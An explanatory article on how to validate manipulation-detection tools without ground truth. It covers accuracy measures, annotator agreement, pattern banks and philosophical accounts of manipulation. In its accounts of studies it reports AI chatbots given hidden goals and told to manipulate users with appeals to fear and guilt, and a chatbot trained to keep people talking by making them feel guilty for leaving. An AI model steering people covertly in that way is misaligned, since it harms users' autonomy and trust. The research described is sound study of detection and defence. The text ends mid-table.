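# Validating manipulation-detection tools when no ground truth exists for what a user has experienced

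## Tools that label manipulation, and the basic measures of a test

Manipulation-detection tools check a conversation, or a person's description of one, for manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence that works through trickery, pressure or a person's weak spots, though its exact meaning is disputed. Most of the newer tools run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer instructs the model to look for a list of tactics, such as gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or perception) and guilt-tripping. People use these tools to check the behavior of partners, managers, websites and chatbots. Validating a tool means finding out how often it is right.

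Nora, an invented user, has lived with Ben for two years. She pastes a month of their messages into a tool, including one Ben sent as she was leaving to see friends, "Go, have fun. I'll be on my own again, it's fine." The tool returns "signs of manipulation: guilt-tripping, 82%". A week later they argue in person, which leaves no record, so Nora types out what she remembers and gets the same result. Ben may well be manipulating her, but he may also be lonely and bad at hiding it. Nora might confront him or leave him because of these results. If the tool had found nothing, she might have stopped worrying.

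People in Nora's position have good reason to want a second opinion. In *Detecting Hidden Harm* (2025), the developer of Tether, an AI model for spotting emotional abuse in texts, describes spending years on messages that felt wrong but never seemed "bad enough" to count as abuse. Tether's list of patterns includes guilt-tripping. The 82% Nora received could be the probability that Ben manipulated her, a rating of how badly he did so, or a measure of how closely his messages resemble stored examples. The App Store listing for *Red Flags Detector* advertises an "unbiased toxicity score", which could be any of the three.

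### Four kinds of tool

When Nora pastes in messages, she is using a tool that reads messages between people. It takes a chat log or a screenshot and returns a list of named tactics, often with a score and some advice. According to its vendor, the iPhone app *Red Flag AI* scans a chat for more than 20 types of red flag, explains the emotional subtext and suggests replies. General chatbots can do this too, and TIME reports that people ask them whether someone has "a pattern of guilt-tripping". Employers can buy a workplace version. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, describes software that scans emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment.

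All these readers miss what people say in person, and much of what gives a written phrase like Ben's "it's fine" its meaning. The University of Warwick team that developed SafeSpeech, a tool that analyses messages as digital evidence, warns that the same phrase may be harmless in one context and signal coercion in another, depending on family structure, personal history, culture and slang.

A live monitor checks a chatbot's replies for manipulation during the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built one that appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. The software sends each exchange to a separate language model, together with definitions of five "dark patterns", meaning tricks that steer people against their own interests. The five are flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, introducing topics the user never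 raised, and harmful advice. If the model finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and shows a question for the user to think about. Some of the definitions are concrete. Brand bias, for example, can mean giving several sentences to one option and only one to its rival, which a reader could check by counting, but guilt-tripping is harder to check this way.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a similar interface, which names the manipulative tactics in an AI adviser's replies, explains them and tracks them over the conversation. In their experiment, the adviser pursued a harmful hidden objective. Among 488 participants, those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who didn't. That figure measures how the warnings affected the people who read them. Nora first needs to know what share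 of the warnings were correct, which the figure doesn't measure.

For her second attempt, which she makes from memory, Nora needs a tool that matches a user's own account to a pattern bank, a collection of manipulation tactics with examples labelled by experts. Aimee Says, a tool for survivors of abuse, works from such accounts. In NO MORE's *The Second Brain*, the makers of Aimee Says describe how a user tells her story and the software turns the fragments into a structured narrative, identifying "power and control dynamics" along the way. The basic method doesn't need AI. Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors, publishes a guide with a list of statements for readers to compare with their own relationship. It asks anyone who relates strongly to a few of them, or at least partly to half, to consider whether the relationship is controlling. This makes the guide a test with a cut-off,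 just as an app's score is. When a tool works from an account, an error can come from Nora's memory or from the matching, and the verdict doesn't show which.

The remaining kind of tool is a classifier that researchers run over a large store of logs to learn how common a pattern is. It shows nothing to Nora. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on scales such as reality distortion, where the AI might lead a user into false beliefs. On that scale, 0.076% of conversations were rated severe. A person's real values seldom appear in a transcript, so the researchers rated the *potential* for what they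 call disempowerment and did not claim that each flagged user had suffered it.

Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels, and over 95% were within one level. This is a loose test, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones.

### Why a spam filter is easier to check

Ground truth is a fact known independently of the tool under test. To test a spam filter, an engineer can take a sample of the messages it blocked and ask the recipients whether they had signed up for them, or follow the links to see whether the shop exists. A hospital testing software that looks for fractures can use a more detailed scan, or a second X-ray taken once the bone has begun to heal, either of which may show a crack too fine to see on the first X-ray. These checks can also be wrong, but whether the bone is broken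 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the first image, and the hospital can investigate it later.

Some tools for dangerous relationships share this advantage. MOSAIC helps assessors judge the risk of violence, and VAWnet, an online resource library on violence against women, describes it as comparing a present situation with past cases "where the outcomes are known". An assault happens on a particular day, and although many victims never report it, an evaluator can often establish afterwards whether it took place. In a year, by contrast, Nora and Ben may have married or split up, but neither outcome would settle whether he was guilt-tripping her when he wrote that message.

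### One table and five measures

Christopher To, a management professor whom Dunham interviewed, advises employers to ask vendors for their rates of false positives and false negatives. Both rates come from a table that compares the tool's answers with what was actually the case. The Watchdog team published enough figures to fill in such a table. Their test chatbot followed a script that specified the turns at which it should produce a dark pattern. To choose a model for the monitor, they ran nine candidates on 90 turns, 30 of which the script had marked for a dark pattern. The best candidate flagged 28 of the 30 marked turns and missed two. It also flagged five of the other 60 turns and left 55 unflagged.

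| | Script called for a dark pattern | Script called for none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 28 | 5 (false alarms) | 33 |
| No alert | 2 (false reassurance) | 55 | 57 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The script here is the reference standard, which is whatever an evaluator uses in place of ground truth to score a tool. The other measures are fractions of the table's totals.

- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are manipulated: 30 of 90, or 33%.
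- Sensitivity is the share of manipulated cases that the tool flags: 28 of 30, or 93%.
- Specificity is the share of the other cases that it leaves alone: 55 of 60, or 92%.
- The predictive value of a flag is the probability that it is correct: 28 of 33, or 85%.
- The predictive value of an all-clear is the same thing for silence: 55 of 57, or 96%.

Sensitivity and specificity are read down the columns, which suits a developer who knows the truth about each case and wants to see what the tool did. Nora has to read along a row, because she has a flag and wants to know whether to believe it. If her 82% is a probability, it means that of every hundred users who get this answer, about 82 have a partner who guilt-tripped them. Predictive values also depend on prevalence, so a figure from a laboratory can't be assumed to hold on Nora's phone.

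None of these numbers means much alone. One of the nine candidates reached 100% sensitivity by flagging 84 of the 90 turns, including 54 of the 60 where the script called for no manipulation. Advertisers prefer to quote overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool gets right, but it depends heavily on which cases are chosen. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared a language model's labels for eight manipulative cues in chatbot replies with human labels. The model's accuracy was 94.8% on one set of replies. An updated version scored 57.3% on a harder set, in which the researchers had included replies that an earlier version had flagged.

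The Watchdog monitor also did worse when the team used it in conversations with 150 participants. Each participant saw 28 chatbot turns, ten of them scripted as dark patterns. On average, the monitor missed about 1.3 of the ten and raised about 4.4 alerts on the other 18, for a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 75%. The predictive value of an alert fell from 85% to about 66%, so roughly one alert in three came at a turn with no scripted dark pattern. Prevalence had hardly changed, so it can't explain the drop. Some decline was to be expected, because the monitor was chosen as the best of nine candidates on a small set and its score there probably owed something to luck. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn against reading the selection figures as accuracy in use.

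### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy shows 72 every time a 70-kilo man steps on it. The scale has excellent reliability, which is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same case agree. Validity is whether the evidence supports interpreting the number as a measure of what it is supposed to measure, and anyone who takes 72 as the man's weight is wrong by two kilos. He can still use the scale to check whether he has lost weight since March, because both readings contain the same error and it cancels out. Validity therefore depends on how a reading is used.

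Nora can test the tool's reliability by pasting in the same messages tomorrow and seeing whether it gives 82% again. This is worth doing because language models often give different answers to the same question on different days. If the figure fell to 30%, she would be right to ignore both results. If it holds, and a second app gives 80%, she has learned that the tools are consistent, but both may still be reacting to something other than manipulation, such as any mention of being alone. The owner of a bathroom scale can check it against a certified 20-kilo weight, but there is no equivalent standard for manipulation.

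### The column nobody can fill in

The headings of the Watchdog table record what the script called for, but the chatbot didn't always follow the script. Two of the researchers read 150 turns from the live study without knowing which ones the script had marked. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 marked turns and in two of the 99 unmarked ones. If the chatbot departed from the script as often in the table's 90 turns, three or four of the 30 cases in the left-hand column don't belong there, and any alert on them is a false alarm counted as a success. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that the script is not "definitive ground truth", and they describe the monitor's apparent errors as disagreements with the script.

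Nora's case doesn't even have a script. To measure her tool's sensitivity, an evaluator would have to gather people whose partners had truly manipulated them and count how many the tool flagged. Specificity would require a second group whose partners had not. Predictive value would require both groups, in the proportions in which they actually use the tool. Every cell of the table depends on knowing who was truly manipulated, and nobody can establish that for messages like Ben's. The messages alone don't show it, Nora is asking because she doesn't know, and Ben is hardly an independent source. The vendor Gaslighting Check, in *How AI Detects Language-Based Manipulation* (2025), advertises that AI models "now exceed 99% in identifying manipulation" but doesn't say what standard was used to decide which cases were truly manipulation. In practice the standard is usually an expert's label, a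 user's report or a script like the Watchdog team's, and any of these can be wrong about a particular case.

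## What the label "manipulated" could be true of

Someone who knew everything about Nora and Ben, including what he was thinking as he typed, would still need to know what "manipulated" meant before filling in the missing column. Ben's message might count as manipulation because its words fit a known tactic, because he wanted Nora to feel guilty, because she stayed at home as a result, because he bypassed her judgement, or because she felt manipulated. Each of these is a possible target, meaning the fact that a manipulation label is supposed to record.

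### Five possible targets

A tactic in the text is the easiest target to check. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* searched for eight tactics taken from a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. It defines an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they have done something wrong or caused harm, by acting or failing to act. Ben's "I'll be on my own again" arguably fits. The evidence is the message and the definition, which two readers who disagree can go through together. Some of the definitions depend on facts outside the text, though. An appeal to fear exaggerates a real danger or invents one, so a reader has to know how great the danger is. Guilt raises a similar problem, because making people feel guilty about a seriously wrong plan may not be manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*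 (2018).

Other accounts focus on the person doing the influencing. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. The influencer's own view of these ideals determines whether an act is manipulative, which is why *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) uses the label "influencer-centered". On this view, Ben is manipulating Nora if he tries to make her feel guilty for going out when he thinks she has every right to go, but not if he sincerely believes that she neglects him, even if he is wrong. Evidence of his intention might be a message to a friend in which he explains his plan, or a habit of trying one approach after another until Nora gives in.

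Klenk (2021) proposes a less demanding condition in *(Online) manipulation*. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether his method gives the other person a good reason for it. Ben could meet this condition without any plan. The evidence would be how he usually tries to get his way and whether he ever offers Nora reasons she could weigh.

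The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act also depends on a change in what people do. As Tappin explains in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Showing such a change requires a comparison, because Nora might have stayed at home anyway. Some researchers combine an effect on people with another target. Smith and colleagues, who tested warnings about a manipulative AI adviser, define AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective but measure how far people's beliefs shift.

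The label could also be true of influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. If an influence works only because nobody notices it, pointing it out should weaken it, and an experimenter can test that. Smith and colleagues' warnings did reduce the shift in beliefs, but a warning might also make people distrust honest advice.

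Klenk objects that manipulation can be open. Nora may know exactly what Ben is doing and still feel too guilty to leave. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. If Nora doesn't accept Ben's influence, she would count as coerced rather than manipulated, though "coerced" seems a strong word for the effect of a sulky text. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also admit that it is hard to say how much a person must be unaware of to count as manipulated, since few users know how an AI system was trained.

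The last thing the label could describe is the feeling of having been manipulated. Sánchez Chamorro and Lallemand (2024), in *Towards a Second Wave of Manipulative Design Research*, used this feeling as a stand-in for the effects of manipulative websites, asking young adults about times they had done something online that they didn't want to do. A person's own report is the best evidence of a feeling, but Nora already knows how she feels and wants an app to tell her whether Ben actually manipulated her.

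### Cases where the targets come apart

In a blatant case, all five targets may be present, so it hardly matters which one a tool reports. The table gives five cases where the choice matters.

| Case | Tactic in the text | Intention | Changed belief or action | Reasoning bypassed | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben tries to guilt Nora into staying. She sees through it and goes out. | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
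| Ben is only sad. Nora feels guilty and stays in. | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A doctor accurately describes a danger. The patient feels cornered and takes the tablets. | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A friend tricks a woman out of going back to an abusive partner. She is glad when she finds out. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| A chatbot trained to keep people talking makes users feel guilty for leaving. | Yes | Disputed | Often | Disputed | Varies |

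Noggle counts Ben's failed attempt as manipulation because he requires only the attempt. Klenk quotes Susser and colleagues as holding that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target is unaware of it. By that standard, the Trojan horse would have been only an attempt if the Trojans had seen through it. Flagging a message that Nora sees through would therefore be correct on Noggle's account but a false alarm under this standard. A tool that reads only the message can't apply the standard, because the words are the same whether or not Nora sees through them.

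Even if Ben is only sad, it is unclear whether he is manipulating Nora. In an example by the philosopher Kate Manne, included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne argues that Joan is manipulating them even though she has no conscious wish to. If Manne is right, Ben could honestly deny that he means to manipulate Nora and still be doing it. Anyone who thinks manipulation has to be deliberate will say that his effect on her is accidental.

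The doctor's warning is frightening because the facts are frightening. A tool that reacts to frightening language would flag it, and a patient who feels cornered might agree. A small change in the case could make them both right. In an early account of manipulation that the Encyclopedia discusses, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the relationship friendly, which they count as manipulation. In a real consultation, the two doctors might differ only in tone of voice, which a transcript does not record.

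The friend's trick has every element discussed here except harm, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a separate question. Their milder example is organ donation, where making people opt out instead of opt in greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia. Some would call this manipulation for a good cause. A tool could correctly flag the friend's tactic as manipulative, but a user who took the flag to mean "this person is harming you" would be wrong.

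Intention is hard to establish for the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system has an incentive, meaning that the behaviour raised its score in training. An incentive isn't enough, because a system that tries things at random may produce a guilt trip by accident. They reserve "intent" for behaviour that can be understood as planning towards an objective, and suggest testing whether the system finds another way to keep its influence over the user when guilt stops working. If it does, planning is a better explanation than accident. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure this. Another option, which the Encyclopedia derives from Klenk's account, is to blame the designers for not taking enough care. A user who wants to end a conversation sees the same words in all of these cases.

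### What happened when Google DeepMind measured tactics and effects

These cases are invented, and in practice tactics and effects may nearly always go together. The DeepMind study tested this by measuring both. Its nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

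Participants first placed their view on an issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. For half of these people, Gemini had instructions not to deceive them or invent facts, and for the other half it had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

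Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments they could invest a bonus in a fund, and in the health experiments they could give up part of it for a trial of a food supplement. The team had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

A second language model checked Gemini's responses on public policy for the eight tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging an outside group.

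The judge is also a detector, so the researchers had to check it. The easier of their two test sets contained clear examples, and two to five professors had labelled them for each tactic. On that set the judge found 93.8% of the tactics, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. On the harder set, two people labelled each response using written definitions, and about 70% of the judge's flags matched their labels.

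The team also asked experts to label a small number of the hard responses, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. The researchers see this as a sign that the judge had captured a more stable idea of manipulation than the laypeople had. With so few responses and both scores so close to zero, it seems safer to conclude that the experts, the judge and the laypeople agreed little with one another about the hard cases.

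The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either number, because the same judge produced both. The judge also rated simulated conversations in which the model was instructed only to help the user decide. It found tactics in 1.9% of those responses, so it doesn't often flag ordinary advice.

The researchers checked whether the extra tactics changed more minds by looking at people who started on the opposite side. The table shows the share who switched sides.

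| | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the share of responses containing a tactic more than tripled, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%. Chance could easily explain that gap, as well as the one in finance. In health, however, the instructions to manipulate made a clear difference. Nobody knows how many more tactics Gemini used in the health conversations, because the team had checked the judge only on public policy and didn't use it elsewhere.

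Changes in behaviour were smaller. About 40% of people signed the petition after talking to Gemini when it was instructed to manipulate them, compared with 34% after reading the cards, and donations did not clearly increase. Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so figures from one country may not hold in another.

The researchers also checked whether particular tactics were associated with changed minds. After fixing an error in how they had filtered the data, they found that people were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when Gemini attacked an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. They didn't correct these figures for the number of tests they ran, so some of the associations may be due to chance. Gemini may also have used guilt when people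 were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked a little.

It is therefore unsafe to infer an effect from a count of tactics, or tactics from an effect. The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to good arguments from Gemini. Participants' impressions weren't much help either. In the policy experiments, people rated how balanced and objective the chatbot had been at an average of 3.70 out of 5 when it had only the hidden goal, and 3.50 when it had instructions to manipulate.

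### Why nobody can say who was steered

In finance, 65% of people changed sides after talking to Gemini when it was instructed to manipulate them, compared with 35% after reading the cards. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the share of people whose minds Gemini changed may be far higher, and the experiment can't identify who they were.

Suppose a flawless experiment randomly assigns a huge number of participants to be steered towards an option or left alone, and records every choice correctly. The option is chosen by 40% of the unsteered people and 60% of the steered people. Everyone belongs to one of four types: those who would choose the option either way, those who would never choose it, those who would choose it only if steered, and those who would choose it only if left alone, because pressure puts them off. The researchers see each person in only one condition, so they can't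 tell the types apart. Two populations with very different mixes of these types could therefore produce these same results.

| | Steering puts nobody off | Steering puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose it either way | 40% | 0% |
| Choose it only if steered | 20% | 60% |
| Choose it only if left alone | 0% | 40% |
| Never choose it | 40% | 0% |

Without steering, the people in the first and third rows choose the option, a total of 40% in both columns. With steering, the people in the first and second rows choose it, a total of 60%. Steering therefore moved between 20% and 60% of people towards the option, and more participants wouldn't narrow the range. Splitting them by age or prior opinion might narrow it, but the same problem would remain within each group.

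An evaluator could assume that steering never puts anyone off the option, which means that exactly 20% of steered people chose it because of the steering. But of every 60 steered people who chose the option, 20 did so because of the steering and 40 would have chosen it anyway, and the data don't show who belongs to which group. Testing each person twice doesn't solve this, because someone who has already had the conversation can't go back to being a person who hasn't.

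The same calculation for the DeepMind finance results gives a range of 30% to 65%, ignoring chance variation. Of the 327 people who changed sides after Gemini tried to manipulate them, between 46% and nearly all did so because they talked to Gemini instead of reading the cards.

The phrase "instead of reading the cards" matters because, Tappin argues, a chatbot has an effect only relative to what people would have done otherwise. In the health experiments, Gemini with only a hidden goal converted fewer people than the cards did, 41% against 46%. The cards presented themselves as reviews from a focus group, and participants may have found them convincing. The same conversations might have seemed to have a large effect if they had been compared with no information at all.

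Tappin finds no such baseline in the AI Act or its guidelines. Nora's case needs one too. Perhaps she would have gone out if Ben had written nothing, but stayed if he had said honestly that he was lonely and wanted company. Whether his message changed her decision then depends on which alternative the evaluator compares it with.

### Three arguments that there is no ground truth

The claim that manipulation has no ground truth can rest on three different arguments, and what an evaluator has to do depends on the argument.

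One of them holds that there is no fact for a label to match:

1. A label can be accurate only if there is a fact for it to match.
2. No set of conditions settles what counts as manipulation.
3. Where no conditions settle a question, there is no fact about the answer.
4. So a manipulation label is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

Some philosophers accept the second step. The Encyclopedia cites Felicia Ackerman, who argues that no feature on the usual list, such as deceptiveness or pressure, is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. It also cites Shlomo Cohen, who holds that cases resemble the standard examples to varying degrees, with no clear boundary. The argument goes wrong at the third step. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but a man with no hair is bald. Cohen accepts that manipulation also has clear cases at both ends.

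The argument does work for borderline cases, and the disagreement over DeepMind's hard examples suggests that there are many of them. These cases have no true label for a statistical method to recover. An evaluator can score the tool only on clear cases and report how much people agree about the others. The developer could also replace the yes-or-no label with a scale, or set a definition for a particular purpose. Cass Sunstein takes this last approach to the law, where he thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the manipulation that governments should regulate.

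A different argument accepts that there is a fact but denies that anyone can get at it:

1. Either Ben wanted Nora to feel guilty or he didn't.
2. The messages don't settle it, and neither can Nora or Ben, who may not know his own motives.
3. To measure a tool's accuracy, an evaluator must know the truth about each test case.
4. So nobody can measure the tool's accuracy.

The second step is often true, and it applies to more than intentions. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether an AI system influenced them is unreliable, because they may not understand how the system works and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Sánchez Chamorro and Lallemand had the same difficulty in their interviews because they were asking about effects that people might never have noticed.

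The third step requires too much. Accuracy is a property of a tool across many cases, and an evaluator can sometimes estimate it without knowing the truth about any single case, just as the steering experiment gives an average effect without identifying who was affected. Doctors do this for diseases that no test can settle, by comparing several imperfect tests that make different mistakes. Researchers can also script manipulation into a conversation, as the Watchdog team did. Neither method can show whether Ben's message changed Nora's mind, because even a perfect experiment can't show individual effects. The argument therefore succeeds against any tool that is said to detect them.

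The remaining argument is about the word itself:

1. "Manipulated" can refer to a tactic, an intention, an effect, a bypassing of reason or a feeling.
2. These can give different answers about the same case.
3. A tool gives one verdict without naming its target, and the people who label its test cases may have another in mind.
4. So there is no single truth against which to score the tool.

This is the most serious objection to tools like Nora's, and the easiest to deal with. Each target can still have its own truth, even though the objection rules out a single truth for all of them. The developer has to say which target the tool reports, and the evaluator has to find evidence suited to that target. The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives similar advice for ethics. She suggests finding the feature that led someone to complain of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem, instead of arguing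 over the definition. Sharma and colleagues did something like this when they rated conversations with Claude for potential disempowerment rather than actual harm.

Nora's result could then read "this message fits our definition of guilt-tripping", with a note that the tool can't determine whether Ben meant it that way or whether it affected her. An evaluator could test that claim by asking people who know the definition well to judge whether the same messages fit it.

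## Expert labels and pattern banks as the standard of comparison

Evaluators can check a detector's claim that messages fit a definition of guilt-tripping against the labelled examples in a pattern bank. Developers also build detectors from these banks. An influential one is MentalManip, a collection of 4,000 film dialogues published by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024). The language models they tested on it are long out of date, but later projects have reused its definition, tactics and labels.

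### How researchers make a pattern bank

The makers of the standard first choose which tactics to include. Wang and colleagues chose 11, drawing on *In Sheep's Clothing*, a book about dealing with manipulative people, and on advice from a psychological expert. If the list leaves out a tactic, a test based on it won't show that the detector misses that tactic. A list can also include innocent behaviour. "Persuasion or seduction", one of the 11, covers the use of charm, emotional appeals or logical reasoning to make people lower their defences, so a good argument could count as manipulation.

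The makers then write a codebook of definitions and rules for annotators to apply. MentalManip's codebook defines manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Annotators can see the language but often have to guess who benefits. "Feigning innocence", which means implying that any harm was accidental, is even harder to label because "I didn't mean to upset you" reads the same whether it is true or a lie. One remedy is to split the question into parts. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) has a language model read Reddit posts about relationships and asks it separately about violence, apparent intent to control, and apparent impact on a partner.

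Manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, so people building a pattern bank have to search for examples. Wang and colleagues googled "phrases manipulative people use" and similar queries, then cut the results down to 175 key phrases. One of the original phrases was "It's fine, nobody cares about me anyway", which is close to what Ben wrote. They also had GPT-4 suggest dialogues, checked 1,378 of its suggestions, agreed with only 464, and used the results to train a second search program. Searching this way risks filling the bank with manipulation that sounds the way websites describe it, while subtler kinds never reach the annotators.

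"Expert labels" often come from annotators with limited expertise. MentalManip used 17 college students, preferring those who had studied psychology or linguistics. Training helps annotators apply a definition, but it also teaches them to copy the trainer. For *SAD* (2026), a dataset of debating strategies, workers labelled 200 practice examples, debate professionals corrected them, and the workers repeated the exercise until they got nearly everything right. Their later agreement partly reflects how well they learned the professionals' habits.

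Several annotators label each text independently, and MentalManip used three per dialogue. Some of the student annotators recognised films such as *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, so they may have known more about the characters than the dialogue revealed. Others said that they saw manipulation too readily after long sessions. Independent labelling doesn't remove errors like these if all the annotators share them.

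Wang and colleagues handled disagreement among annotators by making two versions of the bank, one labeled by majority vote and one limited to the 2,915 dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. The majority version gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. The unanimous version is an easier test because it leaves out the hard cases. GPT-4 Turbo, given a few examples, matched 72% of the labels in the unanimous version and 67% in the majority version. Annotators also disagreed about which tactic was used. In 664 of the 2,818 dialogues that a majority called manipulative, no two annotators chose the same tactic.

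The last step is to match new cases to the bank. A program can look for shared wording, or a language model can compare the case with the definitions. Either method may match cases on irrelevant similarities. GPT-4 Turbo found 88% of the dialogues that annotators had labelled "playing the victim role", but only about 6% of the dialogues it flagged for that tactic had that label. Current models are much better at interpreting text, but they still have to distinguish someone playing the victim from an actual victim.

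### Three lists that don't line up

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 strategies that an AI assistant might use on a person, while *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 techniques of social influence found in teenagers' lives. The table shows the closest matches between the two lists, judged mostly by name.

| Behaviour | Wang and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Szczęsny and colleagues |
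|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel guilty | Playing the victim role, or accusation | Emotional blackmail | Guilt, or show disappointment |
| Flattering someone | Persuasion or seduction | Sycophancy (two kinds) | Flattery |
| Denying what happened | Denial | Fact denial | No entry |
| Appealing to authority | No entry | Authority faking | Authority of person or science |
| Dependence on the manipulator | A weakness of the victim | A tactic | No entry |
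| Joking | No entry, unless it belittles | No entry | Humor |

Ben's message could therefore count as "show disappointment" on one list and as "emotional blackmail", which sounds far worse, on another. Gaslighting, probably the best-known tactic, isn't an entry on any of the three lists. Yue and colleagues divide it among several strategies, including flat denial of facts and subtler ways of changing how a person sees things.

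The lists also have different purposes. Szczęsny and colleagues include humour and gratitude because they are cataloguing influence, much of which is harmless. A detector built on their list would have many answers marked wrong on MentalManip just because the vocabularies differ. An evaluator could translate one list into the other, as the table does, but each row is another judgement that may be mistaken.

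### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually defend their labels by showing that annotators agreed. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who hardly read the messages will still agree fairly often. If two annotators each label a random half of the messages "manipulative", they will both choose "manipulative" for about a quarter of the messages (0.5 × 0.5) and "not manipulative" for another quarter, so they will agree on about 50% by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

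Call the agreement they actually reach *P*, and the agreement expected by luck *E*. The most they could gain over luck is 1 − *E*, and what they did gain is *P* − *E*. Kappa is the share of the possible gain that they achieved:

kappa = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Annotators can agree on 90 of 100 messages both in a set where manipulation is common and in a set where it is rare.

| | Half labelled manipulative | A tenth labelled manipulative |
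|---|---|---|
| Both say manipulative | 45 | 5 |
| Both say not manipulative | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by luck | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness. When manipulation is rare, the annotators agree on only five of the 15 messages that either one flags, compared with 45 of 55 when it is common. The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 also means that kappas from banks with different shares of manipulation aren't directly comparable.

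Other coefficients estimate agreement by luck differently. *ConVAWG* (2026), a set of AI-written dialogues about violence against women and girls, reports agreement of 0.926 among six annotators, measured with Gwet's AC2. For the messages in the right-hand column, agreement by luck would be 18% under Gwet's method, and the score would be 0.88, compared with a kappa of 0.44. A reader who compared 0.926 with another project's kappa could easily overestimate how much better the *ConVAWG* annotators agreed.

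For three or more annotators, Fleiss' kappa averages the agreement over all pairs and corrects for chance. MentalManip reports a kappa of 0.596, which can be reproduced from its counts. All three annotators agreed on 2,915 dialogues, and only one pair out of three agreed on the other 1,085, so average agreement was 81.9%. About 66% of all votes were for "manipulative", so chance alone would produce 55.2% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.819 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552), or 0.596. Since these counts reproduce the published figure, it describes the 4,000 dialogues that survived a quality review and leaves out the other 876 that went to annotators.

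### How far annotators agree about manipulation

By a common convention, an agreement score of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Banks of manipulative conversations tend to score in the moderate range. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show whose contestants vote one another out. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 dialogues from unscripted web videos.

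| | Annotators | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 17 students, three per dialogue | 4,000 film dialogues | 0.596 on whether there is manipulation |
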